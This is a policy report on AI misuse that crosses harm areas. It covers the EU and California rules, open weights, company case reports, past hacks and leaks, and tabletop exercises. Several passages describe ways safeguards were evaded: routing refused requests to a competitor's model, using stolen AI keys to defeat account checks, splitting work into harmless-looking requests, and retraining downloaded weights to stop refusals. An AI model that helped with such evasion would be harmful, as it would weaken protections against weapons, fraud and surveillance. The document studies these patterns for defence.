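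### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, though following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has done so. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarises the four risks that developers who sign the Code must always consider:

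- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

This is wider than the main frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. Signatories must also write scenarios for each risk and run open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour, which addresses part of what Stelling and colleagues found missing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) adds that signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for every risk they identify. OpenAI's compliance framework has no such threshold for manipulation, so it appears to fall short of the Code on this point.

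California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a company could have legal duties for a risk that is too small to track under its main framework.

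SB 53 limits the kinds of incident it covers as well as their size. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or that escapes the control of its developer or user. It also covers cyberattacks and certain serious crimes, but only where the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A cyberattack in which a criminal directed the model at each step would seem to fall outside this definition, however much damage it caused. The law doesn't list influence operations among the incidents it covers.

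Companies' frameworks can cover more than the law requires. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance frameworks both include cyber offence in general, and OpenAI's specifically includes help to human attackers. Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

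Anterola and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures for deaths and damage. The amended act closely follows California's law.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to assess how different risks combine. A framework must describe such things as thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation and model security, but a company could do all of this separately for each threat, though the law also allows a combined assessment. A compound operation could still qualify as a single incident if it caused enough harm in one of the listed ways, but the law doesn't require anyone to look for such operations in advance.

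The European Code comes closer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew up a template framework from the Code's terms (METR, 2025). Under the template, the developer decides whether each risk "and overall systemic risk" is acceptable. The developer must therefore judge the total risk, but does not have to examine whether an operation could use cyber and biological capabilities together. A company could judge the overall risk acceptable just because it found each listed risk acceptable.

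### Who is responsible outside the companies

Governments divide these threats even more sharply than developers do. The table lists the main bodies with responsibilities in each area at the end of 2025.

| Area | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
| Biological | Department of Health and Human Services; White House science office | Cabinet Office; UK Health Security Agency | Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority; national governments |
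| Cyber | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); FBI | National Cyber Security Centre | EU Agency for Cybersecurity; national agencies |
| Influence | Dedicated offices closed or cut in 2025 | National Security and Online Information Team; Ofcom for online platforms | European External Action Service; Commission for large platforms |

The bodies in the first row are best placed to compare threats, because they deal with the models themselves. Of these, the European AI Office enforces a law, while the American and British bodies test models largely through agreements with developers. When the US government renamed its centre in June 2025, it told the centre to concentrate on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In that announcement, the government mentioned foreign influence only as something that other countries' AI systems might spread.

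The United States dismantled much of its separate work on foreign influence in the same year. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that countered foreign information manipulation. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, whose job was to pool information from different agencies.

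Officials defended these decisions by arguing that the offices had interfered with Americans' free speech or duplicated work done elsewhere. The closures removed the people whose main task was to notice influence operations, but some protection remains because the FBI can still investigate foreign agents and intelligence agencies still watch foreign governments. The cuts at the Foreign Malign Influence Center probably matter most for connection gaps, because other agencies can keep collecting evidence but no one is required to combine it. Studies of merged agencies give some evidence on whether a central office does this well.

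The most important gap in the rules on biological misuse concerns made-to-order DNA. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed that deadline and had published no replacement by the end of the year. The government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for suppliers to federally funded institutions to screen orders and for a way to share information about suspicious customers among suppliers.

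Britain issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would introduce binding rules. None of the three then had a general law requiring every supplier to screen its orders. Many suppliers did so anyway, but as long as screening is optional, buyers can turn to suppliers that don't screen.

### Downloadable models and defences elsewhere

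Most safeguards inside an AI system depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run a copy on their own computers, where they can avoid the developer's classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks. They can also retrain the copy to stop it refusing requests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing weights may allow people to remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

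Openness is therefore a shared fault that sets a minimum on the joint miss rate. Publishing a model's weights could defeat a company's defences against biological, cyber and influence misuse all at once, even if those defences were excellent and completely separate. Theft of the weights would have the same effect. This may be why Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security for models that reach any of its three critical misuse thresholds, even though it expects society to adapt more easily to cyberattacks and manipulation than to some weapons.

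Anterola and colleagues allow for this by letting the release figure exceed 1 for open weights. If it were 3, the $200 million of added harm in the invented example would become $600 million. They had little evidence for any particular value, and the right one probably differs between threats. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can leave some protection in place, because the developer does it before training the model and users can't switch it off. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights can require a new assessment, and the company's testers may retrain a model to estimate what attackers could get from it.

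Open weights thus remove nearly every safeguard inside the system, but leave those outside it in place. A hospital can still patch its computers, and a DNA supplier can still refuse an order. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, because a model usually lacks the context to recognise misuse. An email asking an employee to open a document can have the same text whether it is routine or part of a fraud, but the employer's mail filter can check who sent it and where its links lead.

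This argument is most convincing for influence operations, where the text usually looks harmless, and for cyberattacks, where defenders can fix the weakness itself. It is less convincing for biological misuse, where weaknesses are hard to fix and one of the main outside checks, DNA screening, is still largely voluntary. A request for help with a dangerous pathogen can also be recognisable from its content alone. If a hosted model is much more capable than any model people can download, refusing such a request may at least allow time to build defences elsewhere.

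Developers increasingly ask for both. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments place duties on AI companies and also invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. The proposal named four catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and influence operations were not one of them. The plan therefore leaves out the threat for which outside defences make the most sense, in a country that has just closed several of the offices responsible for countering it.

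One mistake by an AI company can't disable all the outside defences, but outside defenders are worse placed to recognise an operation that combines several threats. A DNA supplier sees an order, a security agency sees an intrusion, and a social media platform sees a group of false accounts. The company that hosts a model may be the only one able to notice that the same customer asked for help with all three, and it can't notice this if the customer runs a downloaded model instead.

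## Misuse cases reported by AI companies

The logs that would show whether one customer sought help with several kinds of harm are private, but Anthropic and some competitors publish case studies of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most useful for comparing threats because it covers seven harm areas. Besides biological misuse, cyber misuse and influence operations, these are fraud, surveillance, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (covertly using one company's model to train another's).

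### How many cases cross harm areas

Anthropic files each case under one heading and does not count how many belong under two, so the tally here is the author's own. Each operation that the company numbers or lists separately counts as one case, for a total of 44. A case crosses harm areas if the company's description clearly includes activity that belongs under another of the seven headings. The tally excludes how people got access to Claude, because false accounts and disguised locations are so common that counting them would add fraud to a large share of the cases.

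By this rule, 11 of the 44 cases (a quarter) cross harm areas. Four combine surveillance with influence operations, four combine surveillance with hacking or developing hacking tools, and three combine hacking with fraud. In the table, each of the 11 counts once under its own heading and once under the clearest other area.

| Harm area | Cases filed there | Cases that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 6 | 10 |
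| Influence operations | 9 | 11 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 12 |
| Scams and fraud | 1 | 4 |
| Biological misuse | 5 | 5 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 6 |
| Distillation | 7 | 7 |

Anthropic's headings understate how many of its cases involved fraud. The company filed only one case under fraud, but three groups of hackers listed under other headings also committed it. One of those groups included a man who ran an online shop for stolen payment-card details.

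A looser rule would add seven borderline cases, bringing the total to 18 of the 44 cases, or 41%. One of the seven is an influence operation whose organiser compiled files on journalists and members of the European Parliament. This might count as surveillance or as ordinary, if unpleasant, political research. The percentages are rough because some of the 44 cases combine several operations by related groups.

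A compound operation needs a single aim, so an actor whose misuse crosses harm areas is not necessarily running one. One Iranian group profiled people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora and, in a parallel project, disguised malicious software. Anthropic does not say that the group meant to use the software on the people it had profiled.

None of the 44 cases clearly combined any two of biological misuse, cyberattacks and influence operations. In the closest case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist broke into the systems of at least 14 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and then published a publicly searchable database of people affiliated with a particular political movement. The database could well frighten people out of politics, but Anthropic doesn't describe a hidden campaign to change anyone's opinion. Hacking has supported influence operations before, in cases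 that didn't involve AI, so the lack of a clear combination here probably reflects the small number of cases more than any difficulty in combining the two.

Surveillance appears in eight of the 11 crossing cases, which makes sense because information about people helps both in persuading them and in breaking into their accounts. The companies' safety frameworks give little attention to surveillance or fraud, and OpenAI's main framework tracks neither. A developer that looked for compound operations only among the threats in its framework would miss most of the combinations that investigators have found.

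### What the operations did

One of the clearest compound operations is GTG-84006, which Anthropic filed under influence and linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its operators used a shared AI agent to impersonate a real activist and chat with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was writing the messages. They also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and built profiles of people inside Iran, sorted by details such as city, occupation, political views and arrest history. Anthropic thinks the profiles probably helped them tailor their messages.

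The company rates the reach of influence operations on a six-point scale, where one means the content stayed within a single community on a single platform. It gave this operation a two. That may be a fair measure of the operation's audience, but it doesn't account for the profiles. A list of people in Iran with their politics and arrest records could endanger them if the authorities obtained it, even if nobody read the group's posts. When a company classifies a compound operation under one category, it may also judge the harm by the standard for that category.

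An operation in the Central African Republic, GTG-04001, scored four, the highest rating Anthropic gave. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce daily pro-Russian and anti-French content for a local radio station. The same person regularly updated a record of opposition politicians and forged government documents. Claude refused to name real people as militants, a request Anthropic believes was meant to provoke the security forces into acting against them. If Claude had complied, the influence operation could have led directly to arrests or violence.

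In both of these cases, the profiling and the propaganda went through accounts that one company could see. Anthropic's investigators also cover all seven harm areas as one team, and they had no trouble describing the operations as a whole once they looked. The published cases therefore show no sign of a connection gap between specialists inside the company, but they would not include operations that the team had failed to piece together.

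The third example involves criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In several break-ins they stole the victim's AI keys, which are codes that let a company's software use a model and bill the company's account. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The hacktivist who targeted political parties also ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

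A stolen key saves the thief money and can be sold, but it also makes the thief's requests look like the owner's. This weakens account monitoring and identity checks in every harm area, because the company checked the owner, not the thief. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and never broke into Anthropic's own systems. One group tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, but failed.

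In several other cases, the model refused one part of an operation and helped with another. Two Iranian units built surveillance systems with Claude's help. Claude refused their open requests for profiles and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to write the surveillance software. A request for a database or a browser extension looks like ordinary programming, and its purpose may be clear only to someone who knows the rest of the project. Anthropic makes the same point about a Russian buyer who used Claude to find military and civilian goods through intermediaries, since each request for a price or a list of suppliers was ordinary.

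### Biological misuse stood apart

Only five of the 44 cases involved possible biological misuse, and none of those five included a cyberattack or an influence operation. Anthropic believes that no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its service for biological weapons, so these five are nearly all the cases on public record.

Five cases are too few to show that biological misuse rarely crosses into other areas. If a quarter of all biological misuse did so, the same proportion as in the full set of 44 cases, five cases picked at random would still include no crossing about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Anthropic did not pick the five at random, and it withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and most of the scientific details.

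The five cases also all involve working scientists, rather than the terrorists seeking weapons that people usually fear. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It is concerned because the research could serve either medicine or weapons, several projects had state or military connections, and the users hid their locations. In a separate check of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

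The cases do provide evidence about how well the biology safeguards worked. In one, Anthropic's classifiers confined a researcher working on bird flu to its weakest models, which mostly helped with clerical tasks and planning studies. In two others, work on toxins went ahead almost unhindered, because the company had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. So a strength gap can exist within a single harm area, between the users the safeguard was designed for and everyone else. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard for such work and that the most capable models need vetted access.

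Another biological case exposed a gap between companies' defences. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators then found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform's developers sent it to a competitor's model instead, so customers could still get help even though Anthropic's safeguard had worked. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the affected AI labs and government authorities, but the platform's operator was back within days.

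Biological misuse has one connection to the other harm areas, which is the resellers who offer AI models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't, often through large numbers of false accounts. Resellers appear in the biological, fraud, cyber and distillation cases. One served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to write a grant application about viruses related to smallpox. Some resellers get their access from criminals who steal AI keys, so a theft that a cyber team would investigate can supply access that someone else uses for biology. Anthropic gives no example of a specific stolen key being used this way.

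If resellers enable many kinds of misuse, action against resellers should help against all of them. Anthropic's experience suggests that this action has to be continuous. When the company banned one large group of false accounts used for distillation, the operators quickly moved to a second group.

### Operations spread across several companies

Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations it reported through outside tips. The tip about the Central African Republic came from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. They had already studied the radio station and its funding, and they independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic had the prompts, but without the investigators' help it might not have known whom the operation served.

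The other tip came from OpenAI and concerned someone in Kenya who had returned to misuse its models after a ban. Anthropic then found an operation (GTG-54004) that produced political posts in batches of exactly 50, written to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. The same person used the same method to advertise shops, so without the history OpenAI supplied, investigators might have taken the political posts for more marketing.

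In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to invent news that favoured the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024 (GTG-54006). The output included at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 prompts for images. Claude could not make images, so Anthropic assumes that the prompts went to other companies' models. A company that received one would have seen a request for a picture of a politician or a crowd, without the accompanying false story.

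OpenAI has described a similar division of work. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a probably Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) adds that the group was a repeat offender and that videos made with other companies' tools ended up on YouTube. Each company could see one stage of production, and only the finished videos were public.

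In the one fraud case Anthropic reported, GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio divided the work further. It ran more than 20 dating apps on which roughly three-quarters of the people were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep the conversations going. Claude wrote the personas' messages. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps look genuine, and yet another edited the profile pictures. Any single conversation looked like one on a normal role-playing app. Anthropic shared what it knew with the other companies.

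That operation stayed within one harm area, and other companies held the missing information, so merging Anthropic's biology, cyber and influence teams would not have helped to uncover it. For operations of this kind, agreements to share information between companies may help more than reorganising each company's staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported an operation targeting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li who publishes footage of protests. Anthropic found that a Chinese municipal police unit had used Claude in a programme that monitored Li's X account, and classified the case as surveillance. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for insulting comments to post at his team's account. OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on him. The two operations may be unrelated, but if one organisation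 ran both, each company would have held only part of the evidence and they might have classified it differently.

After finishing a case, companies often share indicators, traces such as web addresses and account names that help others recognise the same operation. Anthropic shared indicators from most of its influence cases with other companies or researchers. OpenAI did the same after it banned a scam network that had advertised jobs in Cambodia, and also told the relevant authorities. Indicators work best for operations that keep using the same websites and accounts. They are less useful for deciding whether two companies with weak suspicions are looking at the same customer, and privacy rules may limit how much a company can say about someone who has not clearly done anything wrong.

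### How other companies' reports compare

OpenAI has published reports on misuse for longer than Anthropic has covered all seven areas, and its investigators repeatedly note that threat actors use multiple services. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) states that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and not always to one AI model. Yet OpenAI also files cases under single labels, such as "Covert IO" (covert influence operation), which is used for several cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

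Misuse that crosses threat areas also appears in OpenAI's earlier cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes two groups, apparently from China, that had used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American lab. Their work included an apparent surveillance operation and anti-American content. Four of Anthropic's cases, from more than a year later, involve the same two areas.

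More recent investigations show that AI may play only a small part in an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started with AI-written social media posts and found a fake institute with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two more campaigns. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Russian operatives set up a research centre for Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Those employees, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

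The operatives also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. A campaign needs a hacker or an insider to obtain real documents, but a convincing forgery can serve the same purpose without either. Better AI might therefore make some compound operations unnecessary. A cyber team would then have nothing to detect, and those who defend against influence operations would have to handle the whole task.

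Google's reports are broader because its threat analysts study attacks on other organisations as well as misuse of its Gemini models. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers Gemini and other companies' tools. It describes a move from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that act on their own, and Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the same shift to customers. An earlier edition of the tracker that year covered AI-driven malicious software and information operations together, which makes them easier to compare but does not show that the same people carried out both.

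Microsoft (2026) made interconnected risk the theme of its annual Digital Defense Report, which covers the year to June 2026. The term refers to the risk that a break-in at one supplier can spread to that supplier's customers through shared software, accounts and AI systems, which is different from a compound operation. In Anthropic's ShinyHunters case, for example, the thieves broke into one software company and then took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. All of that damage fell within cyber misuse, so this kind of risk is a reason for closer cooperation between organisations more than between specialists in different threats.

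### What 832 banned accounts can add

Case studies are few and hand-picked. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger sample in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much damage the activity did or could do.

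The number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). The most dangerous group, whose espionage campaign Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025, had a risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in using an AI agent that linked the techniques together and carried out most of the attack itself. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no category for this.

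Investigators had names for all the techniques the group used but not for their combination, which posed most of the danger. This happened within cyber misuse, where investigators share a catalogue of techniques. A similar problem arises with operations that cross harm areas, and it is likely to be worse between areas that have no common vocabulary.

The study can't show how often cyber misuse is combined with other kinds of misuse, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail about hacking techniques and described them only by those techniques. A hacker who also ran a network of fake news sites would look the same in the data as one who did not. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

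Anthropic could answer the question from its existing records by taking a random sample of accounts banned in each harm area and checking how many had also broken the rules in another. The sample would include the routine cases that companies leave out of their reports, and Anthropic would not have to name anyone.

### How far to trust the cases

Companies publish cases that are new or striking. Anthropic's September report described six cyber operations, very few compared with the 832 accounts, even allowing for operations that use many accounts. An operation that combines two threats is more striking than one that doesn't, so the figure of a quarter may be too high. It may also be too low, because a short description under one heading can leave out activity that belongs under another, and because Anthropic cannot see the parts of an operation that took place elsewhere. The published cases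 do not show which of these errors is larger.

An AI company can sometimes see or stop only a small part of a misuse operation. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on a local model, so banning the consultant's account did not switch it off. In influence operations, Anthropic cannot follow content once someone posts it and has to rely on public sources to find out who read it. OpenAI similarly described itself in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) as only one part of the world of AI, and welcomed reports by Google and Anthropic that helped to give a fuller view of misuse.

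One fair objection is that nobody outside the companies can check most of these claims. The conversations are private, and the company that reports a case also decides who was responsible and how much its model helped. Anthropic also has an interest in the cases it reports. The biological cases support its argument for vetted access, and in the distillation cases it accuses seven of its competitors. Press coverage does not always provide an independent check. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* retold the main cases without quoting any outside expert.

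Outsiders have confirmed parts of several cases reported by AI companies. Microsoft had already published an account of how the Russian spies in one of Anthropic's cyber cases attacked hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. The journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance company's product in 2023, and Anthropic later found someone building a system that closely matched it. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users whose activity overlapped with that of two groups tracked by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. In at least one instance, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send fraudulent messages.

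Anthropic also published many web addresses and account names that others can investigate. Anyone can compare a post by the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa with the text that Anthropic says Claude wrote, but only Anthropic can prove where the text came from. American security agencies made their own accusations about distillation in the same week as Anthropic's report, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed later that month. These sources are not fully independent, because agencies and AI companies share information.

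Some of the admissions also make the report more believable. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude helped one Chinese surveillance operation over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. A company that only wanted to advertise its defences would have left this out.

Outside confirmation is strongest for hacking and influence operations, which leave traces on victims' computers and public websites. It is weakest for biology, where Anthropic withheld the names of laboratories and countries because exposure could harm scientists who may have done nothing wrong. The reason is good, but as a result outsiders can't check the five cases behind the finding that biological misuse was distinct from other misuse.

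## Attacks that cross domains: past cases, exercises and scenarios

Hackers combined cyberattacks with influence operations before AI models were much help with either. In one well-documented case, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, announced in December 2020 that someone had broken into its systems. It was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines at the time.

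Some of the stolen material came from companies that had submitted it in confidence. RAPS's *EMA says leaked documents manipulated* (2021), a news report from a society for regulatory specialists, notes that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that the hackers had accessed documents about their vaccines. In January an Italian security company, Yarix, announced that it had found the stolen documents on the dark web, the part of the internet that requires special software to reach. FDAnews' *Hacked Documents on COVID-19 Vaccines Were ‘Manipulated,’ EMA Says* quotes Yarix's description of 50 files about the authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. EMA confirmed the leak a day later.

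On 15 January EMA said that the leaked files included internal emails about the vaccines' assessment, and that the hackers had manipulated some of them in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Cybercriminals manipulated COVID-19 vaccine files before sharing them* describes a post titled "Astonishing fraud! Evil Pfffizer! Fake vaccines!" that linked to the files.

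After a closer investigation, EMA clarified that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had selected messages from different people, combined screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles. By then, some news outlets had already reported that the hackers had altered the data, a stronger claim than EMA's findings supported.

An organisation can expose a forged email by producing the original. A misleading selection of real emails is harder to answer, because someone has to explain what the regulators were discussing and why it was normal. Security staff can establish which messages are authentic, but they can't explain the science. EMA was both the victim of the break-in and the authority on the vaccines, so its security staff could hand over to its own scientists. The drawback was that EMA had to vouch for its own correspondence.

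By the usual standards of computer security, the damage was limited. According to the news site Security Affairs, EMA said the attack did not affect the timetable for assessing and approving vaccines. EMA did not estimate how much the leak affected public trust. Safeguards against dangerous laboratory work would have been irrelevant, because the case involved no misuse of biology. But trust in vaccines is part of a country's defence against any epidemic, including a deliberate one, and this attack on that trust began with a computer break-in.

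### A leak that changed an election campaign

Stolen documents reached a much larger audience during the 2016 US presidential election. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, found that officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had broken into Democratic Party computers and the email accounts of people working for Hillary Clinton's campaign. The officers published what they stole under invented identities and through WikiLeaks.

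The FBI first warned the Democratic National Committee in September 2015, but for months its agents dealt with a technical contractor, and the party's leaders did not learn of the break-in until the following spring. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the FBI had no formal process for taking such a warning to more senior people in the victim's organisation.

American officials at first regarded the break-in as ordinary spying. When the emails appeared in public, the operation became election interference, which called for a different response from different people. The Senate committee found the government poorly prepared for this. Officials also feared that a public warning would look partisan, or would damage confidence in the vote and so help Russia.

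This is close to a connection gap. The FBI knew about the break-in, the party's leaders knew how much harm the emails could do, and social media companies could see the accounts that promoted them. But hindsight makes the gap easy to overstate. Foreign spies had also broken into both main campaigns in 2008 without publishing what they took, so no one could infer from the break-in alone that a leak would follow. The effect on the election result is unknown, and US intelligence agencies said in January 2017 that they had not tried to assess it.

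### A cyberattack that interrupted vaccine production

The GRU was also behind NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through an update to Ukrainian tax software in June 2017. The White House called it part of Russia's effort to destabilise Ukraine, but the program reached many foreign companies too, including the American drug maker Merck.

Merck told its shareholders that the attack had disrupted its manufacturing, research and sales. It borrowed doses of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against a virus that causes cervical cancer, from a stockpile kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The loan reduced Merck's recorded sales by about $240 million in one quarter. Merck attributed the borrowing partly to the production shutdown caused by the attack and partly to unexpectedly high demand.

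There is no sign that the attackers were interested in vaccines, so specialists who watch for biological threats would have had nothing to notice. The people responsible for securing Ukrainian tax software were not responsible for American vaccine supplies. The stockpile helped because it can cover a shortage whatever the cause, whereas classifiers and investigators have to recognise an attack and put it in the right category to reduce the harm.

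How the attack was classified did matter in deciding who paid for the damage. Merck's insurers argued that their policies excluded acts of war, and a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023.

These three cases became well known because they were unusual, and they cover only some of the possible combinations. The two that deliberately crossed domains combined hacking with influence operations, and neither involved biological misuse. This is consistent with Anthropic's reported cases, in which biological misuse was also separate from other kinds of misuse.

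### What players in exercises found to be nobody's job

Governments and research organisations use tabletop exercises to study crises that have not happened. Organisers describe an invented crisis in stages, and officials or experts discuss what they would do at each stage.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has run several exercises with the Munich Security Conference. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth, held in February 2025. The 14 participants included the chief executive of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, the head of the German armed forces' microbiology institute and the founder of a Chinese AI safety organisation. Over three rounds, they discussed a fictional pandemic caused by extremists who had used AI tools for biological design.

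The discussion led to six findings. One was that existing security arrangements are not equipped for biological threats that involve AI, although there are several points where someone could intervene. Another was that countries have no official forum to assess such threats together and coordinate a response. The two co-chairs add in their foreword that institutions such as the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, lack the abilities and speed to fill the gap.

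This problem predates AI. In an earlier exercise about an outbreak in a fictional country, NTI found major gaps in coordination and information sharing between health and security officials. Participants disagreed about whether the United Nations needed a permanent coordinator and how much effort to put into finding the culprits while the disease was still spreading. Health officials can treat patients without knowing who released a pathogen, but security officials need to know to prevent another release, so each group has reason to think the other's work can wait.

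A group that favours international cooperation on biosecurity designed both exercises, and the recommendations in the 2025 report are its authors' own, so the call for more cooperation is unsurprising. The reported friction between health and security officials is better evidence, because it came from how the participants behaved.

The research organisation RAND Europe worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila on exercises about cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members. In the first round, criminals were using a fictional government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally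 capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

The officials found three important tasks that no one had done in advance:

- Nobody had agreed on when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so players spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it.
- National agencies had no overall assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to attacks that used AI, so they could not decide what to protect first.
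- The government could not evaluate the model itself and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell it.

The third problem was partly built into the exercise. The organisers had decided that the government publicly supported the developer, which made it awkward for the players to challenge the company. The debate about what counts as a crisis is more informative. It came up in all three countries, and it would be just as relevant to an outbreak or a disinformation campaign. An operation that spans several domains makes such a debate more likely, because each agency might consider its own part too small to be a crisis.

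In the United States, RAND ran a larger series of ten exercises on biological threats, with 119 participants, including senior government officials and subject experts (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). In the scenario, an AI-generated virus was released by accident, and several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons.

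Participants' recommendations depended on their answers to a few basic questions, including whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The second question matters for how defences are divided, because restrictions on a model's biological abilities protect against one kind of harm, while investigators who follow a dangerous group may discover whatever it is planning.

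The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Like the vaccine stockpile, early detection is useful whether an outbreak is deliberate, accidental or natural, and whether or not anyone used AI. But it does nothing about cyberattacks or influence operations, so it gives general protection only within public health.

RAND has used the same series to study other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which participants played the US National Security Council's committee of senior officials. Repeating a scenario with different people helps organisers separate problems that groups share from the habits of one group, but every group still faces the same invented situation.

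The US cybersecurity agency CISA has practised sharing information between companies and government. SecurityWeek reports that one of its exercises looked at how government agencies, companies and international partners would work together on a cyber incident involving AI. CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise. This is more practical than a general call for coordination, because the second exercise could show whether the playbook helped. This work covered security incidents in AI systems, so it did not address what a company should do if a cyber incident also suggested that someone was misusing biology.

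Few of these exercises give influence operations a large part. However, a report on a cyber-conflict exercise by the think tank ISIS Malaysia (2026) opens by describing disinformation and cyberattacks as parts of the same slow escalation.

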